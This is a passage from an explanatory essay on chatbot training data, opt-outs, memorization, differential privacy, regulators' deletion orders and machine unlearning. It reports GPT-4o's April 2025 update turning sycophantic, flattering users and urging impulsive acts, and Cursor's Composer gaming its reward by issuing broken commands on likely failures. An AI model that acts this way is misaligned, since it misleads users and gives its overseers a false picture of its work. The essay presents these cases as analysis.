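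The table also shows how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Carlini and colleagues found that repetition makes text easier to extract, while Zhang and colleagues found that it makes each copy less memorized. In the third row, the number is easy to extract (60%), but any one copy adds only one percentage point.

The second row is a real risk for people who repeatedly use a chatbot for the same purpose, such as a freelancer who pastes in invoices. Companies remove duplicate text, but fifty different letters that share one number aren't duplicates. Wei and colleagues tested something similar by training a model on reworded versions of the same biography. The model could still supply the private details. When the biographies appeared often enough, it supplied them from a name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies.

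OpenAI's masking tool helps more in this case than its miss rate alone suggests. If it catches 98 of every 100 phone numbers, only about one of the 50 copies will remain, which moves the tenant from the second row to roughly the first. But if the number is in an unfamiliar foreign format, the tool may miss it in all 50 letters.

### When other people's data disappear

How exposed a person is also depends on who else is in the data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) identified the training examples that were easiest to attack, which tend to be outliers. When they removed those examples and retrained the models, other examples that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack.

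Suppose ten people in the training data have written about the same rare disease, and the three with the most unusual cases opt out. The other seven may become the outliers, and a model trained without the three may then retain more about each of the seven. Opting out, even for good reasons, can therefore slightly increase the risk for people who stay in. The researchers make the same point about unlearning, in which a company changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

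People have no duty to leave their medical history in the training data to protect strangers, so this isn't a reason to stay in. But it does undermine the common plan of deleting a company's riskiest examples and considering the rest safe. The researchers concluded that such defences are unlikely to work without training that gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. A training method A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit and any set O of possible models,

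P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O) + δ

Suppose D contains the tenant's text, D′ leaves it out, and O is the set of all models that would reveal the tenant's phone number. The formula then limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model when the company includes the text. The limit also applies with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance that should be close to zero.

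Software usually does this in two steps each time it adjusts the model's weights. It limits how much any one unit can change them, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. The model can still learn patterns that many units share, but it learns little of what only one unit contributes.

The guarantee leads directly to a limit on Feldman's memorization score. Subtracting the probability without the example from both sides gives

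memorization ≤ (e^ε − 1) × P(right without the example) + δ

With ε = 0.1, e^ε − 1 is about 0.105, so training on an example could raise the model's chance of getting it right by at most about a tenth of the original chance. Opting out would remove only that increase, so it would change almost nothing.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), which fits the description of the private model OpenAI mentioned to Canadian regulators, has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, if the model would produce a detail one time in a million without training on it, training on it can raise that to at most about seven times in a million. This strongly protects details that are hard to guess, such as a phone number or a password.

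The protection is weaker for things that are easy to guess. If the model without the tenant's text would answer correctly 12% of the time, the formula allows up to 88% with it. In a street where many flats have mould, a model could in principle become much more accurate about whether a certain tenant has it without breaking the guarantee. Actual leakage is usually far lower than these worst cases. Google tested about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data and detected no memorization, whereas its ordinary Gemma models all showed some.

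VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. During training, Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones, so a long document could fill several sequences. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, with each repetition counted as a separate unit. If a guarantee covers one sequence with ε = 2, the guarantee for a person whose text fills three sequences weakens to ε = 6, and e⁶ is about 400. For ten sequences, ε is 20 and e²⁰ is nearly half a billion, so the guarantee limits almost nothing. VaultGemma trained on web pages, code and scientific articles, but the same arithmetic would apply to a chatbot user with dozens of long conversations.

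A company could instead protect each person's data as a whole, capping the combined effect of all their chats. The training software would then have to know which chats came from the same person, and de-identification is meant to remove that link. Giving all of a user's chats the same random label would keep the link but make the chats somewhat less anonymous. Protecting whole people would also usually require more noise, because one person's chats together can change the model's weights more than a single sequence can.

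VaultGemma's team warns against using differential privacy only in the later stages of training, because the model may already have memorized personal details in pretraining. This matters less for an opt-out if the company uses chats only in post-training. A guarantee for that stage alone would then cover the chats, though not web data about the same people. It should also cost less than training the whole model privately.

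Training a model privately throughout makes it much less accurate. On a test of trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2, against 39.8 for Google's ordinary model of the same size. Rare facts are hard to learn without memorizing something, as Feldman's theory predicts. Feldman also calculated that some groups lose more accuracy than others. In one hypothetical mixture of two groups, limiting memorization by half added about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for one with 10,000. People whose language or illness is rare in the data would lose the most from a private model, and they are also among those whose data an ordinary model is most likely to memorize.

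The stronger the privacy guarantee, the less an opt-out changes. If ε were 0.1 for everything a person had ever typed, the next model would be nearly the same whether or not that person had opted out and whether or not the company had obeyed the setting. The opt-out would still help against leaks of stored files, such as the 53 images.

Even a guarantee this strong for individuals would let groups influence the model. If a thousand nurses acted together, an ε of 0.1 for each would add up to 100, which is no limit in practice. Groups need to have this influence, because a model that learned nothing from a thousand nurses wouldn't learn anything from anyone.

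## What the April 2025 GPT-4o update learned from users in bulk

One person's chats almost never change how a chatbot behaves, but many users' combined reactions can. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more flattering. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but by then it had reached everyone who used the model, including people who had opted out of training.

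### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it added in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering people, the model had endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

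If a tenant had shown GPT-4o a letter threatening to stop paying rent, a useful answer might have warned that withholding rent can lead to eviction. A sycophantic answer would have praised the tenant's courage and suggested sending the letter that night. The tenant, still angry, could easily have given the sycophantic answer a thumbs up and regretted it a month later, after the rating had gone into the training data.

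### How ratings can tip the balance

In reinforcement learning, software scores each of the model's answers with several reward signals, and training favours the answers with the highest totals. OpenAI's signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI hasn't explained how it turned clicks into scores. No user rates the answers a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would have reacted.

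The invented scores below are an example of how such a signal can change the result. A candid reply to the tenant scores slightly higher on the main signal, while a flattering one scores much higher on the user signal.

| Reply | Main signal | User signal | Total if the user signal counts for 10% | Total if it counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

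Training makes the model more candid when user feedback has a 10% weight and more flattering when it has a 30% weight, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI believes something like this happened. It wrote that the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

We don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they may have made the model flatter users more. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models, and it hasn't published such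 a comparison.

OpenAI's two posts also leave some doubt about how new the signal was. In the first, the company described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it called the signal an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had used an extra reward of this kind, and called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

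Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. In its posts, OpenAI doesn't mention whether the A/B test excluded people who had opted out of training. A literal reading of an opt-out wouldn't require that, since counting clicks to choose between two finished models isn't training, so someone who had opted out might still have helped decide which model everyone got.

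### Meta's test of a single signal

Researchers at Meta have published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much user feedback counted in training. The feedback was the heart that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and weighted its score at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

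They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without the signal, and the one with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The smaller gain is uncertain, because its margin of error runs from under 1% to about 19%.

The answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The models also began ending conversations, because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly exchange. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

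This makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, because a modest user signal was enough to change a model's manner when nothing else differed. But Meta's baseline was a different model, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from ratings.

The signal came from a small and unusual group of users. Only about one answer in a thousand received a heart, and the researchers raised their share to one in ten when they trained the reward model. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who used the chatbot for tax questions and never reacted to its answers would still have received the new tone, despite having had almost no influence on it.

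Companies also have a commercial reason to train on hearts, even when helpfulness scores fall. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week, though this is only a correlation.

### Cursor trains on what programmers accept

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has used users' reactions to change its models much faster. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained the feature on those choices.

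In their simplified example, a suggestion that the programmer accepts earns the model 0.75, one that the programmer rejects costs it 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The model doesn't need a separate filter, because training discourages poor guesses. This method requires users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day and collected data from each within about two hours.

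The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 250, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 253. So programmers got nearly the same amount of useful help and had over a quarter fewer suggestions to reject.

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. This is close to the continual updating that *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposed. In A/B tests, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

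Composer also learned to score well without doing good work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a low score. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Whether an edit survives is probably a better measure of its value than a thumbs up, since the programmer has to keep working with the result, but this signal still needed supervision.

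Programmers who turn on Cursor's Privacy Mode keep their data out of this training. When it is off, Cursor may train on their code, prompts and actions in the editor, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. According to an older version of Cursor's *Security* page, more than 50% of users had Privacy Mode on, a figure that the programmer Willison (2025) noted in May of that year. The current version of the page omits it.

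Published opt-out rates are rare, but this one isn't a reliable guide to ChatGPT's. At the time, Cursor turned Privacy Mode on by default for every member of a team, so many users who had it on hadn't chosen it themselves. The users with Privacy Mode on also weren't a random half of the user base, so professional teams would have been underrepresented in the training data, and hobbyists and freelancers overrepresented. If engineers at a bank rejected suggestions that ignored the bank's own coding rules, for example, the model would have had fewer chances to learn from those rejections. The new Tab model still became Cursor's default.

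The case also shows that many opt-outs may do little to slow a company down. Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so losing half of them would still have left about 200 million.

### Learning from what people type

Most users never click on a rating, but many react in words. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used a model to classify users' messages in WildChat. In nearly 27% of them, the user tried the same request again and gave some feedback, such as the tenant's "make it firmer". Only about 1% were praise. In one of the paper's methods, a model rewrites its earlier answer to address the feedback, and training favours the rewrite over the original.

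Training on this kind of feedback without filtering it for quality raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a test based on real users' conversations by only 2.5 points. With the filter, the gain was 23.4 points. A company that trains this way therefore has to decide which users' complaints to use, and its filter may exclude some unusual tastes even if the users who have them haven't opted out.

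The number of people mattered as well as the amount of data. Training on short histories from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. If most people opted out and a few enthusiasts stayed, a company might still have plenty of text but learn less from it.

Praise is also hard to trust because users sometimes praise a chatbot for going along with a request it should have refused. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) saw this in examples from two collections of real chats, which they studied in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They also found that the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Han and colleagues found something similar at Meta, where the reward model trained on hearts sometimes marked down proper refusals.

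### What a large number of opt-outs would do

If the people who opt out resemble those who stay, the company only has less data. Extra data usually helps less as a collection grows. If ten times as much data cut a model's errors by a fifth, however large the collection, losing a random tenth of the data would raise errors by about 1%, and losing half would raise them by about 7%. A company with far more chats than it uses could avoid this increase by sampling more of the remaining chats.

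The result is different when the people who opt out have different tastes from those who stay. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users opt out, and 70% of them dislike flattery, compared with 40% of the other 900. Then 70 + 360 = 430 users, or 43%, dislike it. The company can train only on the 900 who stayed, 40% of whom dislike flattery, so its data make flattery look slightly more popular than it is.

This error equals the share of people who opt out multiplied by the gap between the two groups, here 10% × 30 points = 3 points. If people who opt out feel the same about flattery as everyone else, there is no error, however many opt out. No public study has compared the two groups' tastes in chatbots. People who opt out may well be warier of AI companies and of flattery from their chatbots, but that is a guess.

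With the same 30-point gap, the error grows as more people leave.

| Share who opt out | All users who dislike flattery | Users still in the data who dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.3% | 40% |
| 10% | 43% | 40% |
| 30% | 49% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% | 40% |

Once more than a third of users have opted out, the training data comes mostly from people who don't dislike flattery, even though most users do. More than a third of Cursor's users opted out, but their reasons had little to do with whether they liked flattery.

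An error of 3 points would matter mainly in close cases. In the earlier example, with the user signal counting for 30%, the flattering reply beat the candid one by 0.02. If keeping the 100 opted-out users in the data had raised the candid reply's user score by 0.03 and lowered the flattering reply's by the same amount, the flattering reply would still have won, but by only 0.002. A slightly larger change would have reversed the result.

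Ratings also depend on who gives them. Suppose that, among the 900 people who stay, those who like flattery rate 2% of their answers and those who dislike it rate 1%. If everyone receives the same number of answers, people who dislike flattery will give only a quarter of the ratings, though they make up 40% of the group. That is a drop of 15 points, five times the change caused by the opt-outs.

There is some evidence that people who dislike flattery talk to chatbots less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users write about sycophantic chatbots and found that some who noticed the flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. These users may never have changed their training setting, but they leave few reactions to the chatbot's manner. The study doesn't measure how many people do this.

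Because of the feedback exception, a thumbs down from someone who has opted out can still influence the next model. People who mainly want a more candid chatbot would probably do more good by rating flattering answers down than by withholding their data. For people who opt out for privacy, the chatbot may come to match their tastes a little less, though the effect for any one person is negligible.

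### Opting out as a protest

Some researchers see withdrawing data as a form of collective bargaining. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines a data strike as withholding or deleting data to reduce what an organisation can use for its technology. A group of ChatGPT users who agreed to switch off training until OpenAI changed a policy would fit this definition.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated such strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products, in *Data Strikes*. They concluded that strikes can be effective and that users have more power over technology companies than over other kinds of company, though organisers face trade-offs. A recommender is an unusually good target because it relies on what people with similar tastes have chosen, and nobody else can supply that information. A chatbot gets most of its knowledge of language and the world from pretraining, which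 a strike by its users would not affect.

Strikers can have more effect by withholding data on a narrow subject. *Data Leverage* gives the example of people who withhold their data on one genre of film, which makes recommendations worse for that genre only. It also suggests recruiting heavy users, whose data have disproportionate influence. For a chatbot, the equivalent groups might be translators between two less common languages, or programmers who use a specialised tool.

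Users can also do more than withhold their data. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) proposes giving it to a company's competitor. A ChatGPT user could do this by opting out of training there and allowing it on Claude. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that deliberately alter their data to get a particular result from an algorithm, and found that poor coordination could cut such a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. That result concerns altered data, but organisers of an opt-out would face a similar difficulty, since the opt-out is weaker if half its supporters forget the second switch in Copilot or keep rating answers.

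### Whether companies can do without users

The main objection to all this is that companies can replace whatever users withhold. They can pay people to rate answers, have stronger models write examples, or build artificial tasks that software can mark. Liu and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. They trained two small models on 20,000 conversations in which a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, had rewritten the answers. Rewrites that took the user's complaint into account often worked best on short questions, but on a harder test the models did better when GPT-4o-mini had ignored the complaint and answered the original question. One of the models scored 56 when trained on answers to randomly chosen WildChat prompts and 32 when trained on answers that used the feedback. The prompts still came from real users, though, so the experiment replaced only their reactions.

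Coding companies have found substitutes too. GitHub refined the edit suggestions in its Copilot coding tool with an automatic grader, which let it learn from unlabelled code. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvements in the company's later model to longer training, more complex artificial tasks and new learning methods.

Users are harder to replace when a company wants to know how they will react. The Cursor researchers who worked on Composer found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* compares two models trained on the same users' prompts, only one of which had a reward model that took each user's past conversations into account. The two models scored almost the same on two standard tests. When answers were judged on how well they suited the particular user, the model trained with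 the histories beat ChatGPT's original answers in 61% of comparisons, and the other model did so in 53%.

Paid testers have their own biases, and Han and colleagues built Meta's system because they doubted that expert raters represent ordinary users. But in April 2025, OpenAI's testers sensed the problem while the figures from users looked good. A company worried about the missing 3 points could also survey users directly. If nearly everyone replied, a random sample of 10,000 users would show the share who dislike flattery to within about one point, and the company wouldn't need to train on any of their chats.

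## Deletion orders and attempts to make trained models forget

Opting out affects only later training. If a tenant opts out in May, a model trained on the tenant's letters in March does not change.

Regulators have reached different decisions on whether a company may keep a model that it built on data it shouldn't have used.

### Everalbum had to destroy its models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app that about 12 million people had installed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of misleading users about face recognition and photo deletion. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company implied that it used face recognition only on the photos of people who had turned the feature on, but it turned the feature on for everyone in 2017, and most users could not turn it off until 2019. The company also told people that deactivating an account would delete their photos, then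 kept the photos indefinitely.

Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public pictures to train its own face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. When it finally asked users whether they wanted the face recognition feature, about a quarter of the roughly 300,000 who answered turned it off. This is one of the few public figures on what people choose when a company requires them to decide.

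The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, finalized in 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and 90 days to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with the faces of users of its Ever app. The company had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury.

The order's rule about models went beyond the deception, making no exception for models trained on willing users' faces. Everalbum's last training set, from August 2019, used only photos of people who had turned on face recognition, and all four of its training sets excluded deactivated accounts. The FTC was taking away what the company had gained from its users' photos as a whole. Rebecca Slaughter, then the agency's acting chair, compared this to making a company give up money it had earned through deceptive marketing, in remarks reproduced by the law firm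 Weil (2021).

Everalbum renamed itself Paravision and stayed in business. In its report to the FTC a year later, Paravision said that it had deleted what the order covered and that the technology it was selling had not learned from Ever photos. It said it now trained instead on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images from suppliers who had to obtain consent. It also said it ranked among the world's best in official accuracy tests. The FTC could demand records and interview staff to check the company's sworn statements, but the order didn't provide for any technical test of the new models.

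### Amazon could keep what Alexa had learned

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa stores each request as a recording and a transcript. Amazon told users they could delete their recordings, but the FTC alleged that it erased the files in some places while keeping transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. Some location data also remained after users deleted it, a problem Amazon discovered in early 2018 and didn't fully fix until early 2022. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. According to the FTC, their recordings were valuable to Amazon for training because children speak differently from adults.

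In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million without admitting the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) bars Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve any "Data Product", a term that includes models, once it has processed the deletion. But the order "does not limit" Amazon's use of products it created before processing the deletion.

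Suppose a parent asked Amazon in 2019 to delete a child's recordings, but Amazon kept the transcripts and used them in 2020 to improve Alexa's speech recognition. If Amazon then deleted the transcripts in 2022, the order, on a plain reading, let it keep using the 2020 model, even though Amazon had improved that model with data it should already have deleted. After the order, the rule for Alexa was much the same as Anthropic's current rule for deleted chats.

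The $25 million penalty was equal to roughly 23 minutes of Amazon's revenue that year.

### Iruda repeated messages from a database

The South Korean company Scatter Lab ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analysed people's private messages and gave them relationship advice. It used about 9.4 billion of those messages, from 600,000 people, to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Soon after its release in the winter of 2020–21, people reported that Iruda was giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers (Kim, 2021, *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*).

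Iruda could disclose personal information that no model had memorized. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, Scatter Lab had also built a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties, and Iruda replied by choosing one of them. If a woman had once texted her address to a boyfriend, Iruda could send that message to a stranger. Deleting the message from the database would have stopped this immediately, without changing the model's weights.

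Scatter Lab claimed that it had de-identified the database and that the model posed "absolutely no risk" because it held only number sequences, Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. But South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the company had trained its algorithms on data without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

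In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, for eight violations. The main violation was training a chatbot on users' messages without their consent, since accepting a clause about "new service development" did not count as agreeing to this. Jo also mentions corrective orders in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, but published accounts of the decision don't describe any order to destroy the model. Scatter Lab had already promised to discard the model and the database once the investigation ended.

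Some of the people whose messages Scatter Lab used also sued the company. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded them up to 400,000 won each and rejected the company's argument that it had disguised the data well enough, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, which lists the case as under appeal.

South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, went further in January 2025. The payment company Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million people to Alipay without proper consent, and Alipay had used it to build a model that scored how likely each customer was to run out of money. The regulator ordered Alipay to destroy the model (PIPC, 2025). Deletion clearly made sense here, because the model's only purpose was to score people using data Alipay shouldn't have had.

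### Ways to take data out of a model

Instead of ordering a company to destroy a model, regulators could order it to remove the data's influence from the model. This is much harder than deleting a file, because training spreads the influence of each example over many weights that also encode what the model learned from other examples.

The only sure way to make a model forget data is to train it again without that data. Nobody would retrain a leading model for one person, but a company doesn't always have to start from the beginning. If it used chats only in post-training and kept a copy of the model from before that stage, it can restart from the copy. It can also wait for the next model and leave out everyone's deleted chats at once, as Anthropic promises to do. Waiting works only if the new model doesn't start from the old one's weights or learn from its output.

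In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to make retraining faster. A company splits its training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote. If someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose part held that person's data. The researchers also saved copies of each model at intervals, so that they could restart from the last copy trained without the deleted data. This sped up deletion by 4.63 times on shopping records and 2.45 times on photos of house numbers, but by only 1.36 times on the much larger ImageNet.

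Sharding saves little retraining when many people ask for deletion. If ten people whose data is in randomly chosen shards ask, the company has to retrain about 8 of the 20 models, and if 100 people ask, it has to retrain nearly all of them. One person whose 200 chats are scattered across the shards can also force it to retrain nearly all of them. The company could avoid this by keeping each person's chats in one shard, but then it has to know which chats belong to the same person. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model, and the company has to run all 20 to answer one question.

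Approximate unlearning changes the finished model directly. The simplest version runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the tenant's letter less likely, while also training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, used a subtler method on a Llama model that knew the Harry Potter books. They gave a copy of the model extra training on the books to see which words became more likely. They then replaced those words with generic ones and trained the original model on the altered text. This took about one hour on a single graphics chip, compared with more than 184,000 chip-hours for the model's pretraining. Afterwards the model could barely discuss Harry Potter, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

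To make a model unlearn a chat, a company first has to find the chat. OpenAI can't link a de-identified chat to the tenant, so even with a perfect removal method, it would have trouble knowing which text to remove.

An output filter, which is cheaper still, checks each answer and blocks it if it contains, for example, the tenant's phone number. The model keeps whatever it learned, and someone may get around the filter by asking for the digits as words or in reverse order. Filtering a name can also stop the chatbot from discussing other people with that name. If the tenant mainly wants to keep strangers from seeing the number in ChatGPT, a filter may be enough, but the company would have to store the number the tenant wanted it to forget.

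### Unlearned information often comes back

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the information or may only have stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested which had happened in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After unlearning, they retrained models on some of the facts it was meant to remove, then asked about other facts from the same set that nobody could work out from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, at least for information from pretraining. If unlearning had erased those other facts, the models should have done no better than guess, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

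Models can recover supposedly forgotten knowledge without more training. Companies often quantize models, which means rounding their weights to fewer digits so that they run on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, the figure rose to 83%.

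For example, suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.237 to 0.231. Rounded to the nearest tenth, both become 0.2, so rounding erases the effect of unlearning. Methods that preserve a model's other abilities do so partly by changing the weights very little, so rounding easily erases their changes. Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage to those other abilities.

These results matter most for models that anyone can download. The tenant's landlord can't retrain ChatGPT or round its weights, but OpenAI can. A company that made a model unlearn someone's data and then rounded its weights to save money could undo the unlearning without noticing. These experiments also mostly tested facts and books that the models knew well. The extraction experiments showed that a detail from one chat leaves a much fainter trace, so there may be little to recover. Nobody has published a test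 on real users' chats.

Ideally, a company would compare the altered model with one trained without the data and find no difference. But if it could afford to train the second model, it wouldn't need unlearning. In practice, it has to try several ways of recovering the information from its own model, and even if they all fail, a better method might succeed.

### Whether a model contains personal data

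Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. That right could extend to the model's weights if they contain the tenant's data. Otherwise it covers only stored chats and what the chatbot writes.

Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that the weights and pieces of words stored in a model lack the direct link to a particular person that would make them personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, this means that storing a model isn't processing personal data, but people can still ask for the deletion or correction of a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The law firm MoFo (2024) notes that under this view, which Denmark's regulator shared, others could lawfully use a model even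 if the company that trained it broke the law in doing so.

The obvious objection to the Hamburg view is that models sometimes repeat personal details. On that view, a chatbot may produce a name and birth date without its model storing them as a record, but it is hard to see why that should matter to the person concerned. A compressed photo is still a photo of someone, even though nobody could recognise the face by reading the file. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, in which the information is reached through the prompt, so whether a model holds personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt in a given application.

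In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract data about people in the training set from it, or that a user will get such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Regulators have to judge this case by case, allowing for any means that someone might reasonably use. *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024* argues that the board had to reject the claim that storing a model never involves personal data.

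Under the board's test, repetition in the training data matters a great deal. A freelancer who pastes the same phone number into 50 invoices might be able to show that a model trained on them holds personal data, but a tenant whose number appeared in one letter probably couldn't, even if the company trained the same model on that letter.

The board also said that if a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the unlawful part of the data. If that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

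The Hamburg regulator seems to have changed its mind. In May 2025 a court in Cologne heard and rejected a consumer group's attempt to stop Meta from training on Europeans' public posts. The legal scholar Pesch (2025) reports that, according to two independent sources, the regulator explicitly gave up its earlier view at the hearing.

Later rulings on related questions haven't settled the matter. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that data with the names removed can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the people. That fits the middle position. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as copying. A week earlier the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the pictures it learned from, because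 it didn't store them. Both were copyright cases decided at first instance. But the Munich court's reasoning would weaken the position of a company that admits its model can recite a customer's address but denies that the model contains it.

### Whether deletion orders can deter

Orders to destroy models are rare. Before the Everalbum order, the FTC required the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms in 2019, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. But no regulator is known to have made a company destroy a leading chatbot's model.

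Cost is the usual explanation for why regulators order some models destroyed and not others. A leading model can take hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and many people and businesses depend on it. Destroying it because the company ignored some opt-outs would punish users who did nothing wrong, and any one person's chats usually have almost no effect on the model. The cases fit this explanation. Regulators ordered the destruction of a photo company's face recognition and a narrow credit-style score, while Amazon kept Alexa, which millions of people used. But a handful of cases can't prove the explanation, and the Alexa order was a negotiated settlement.

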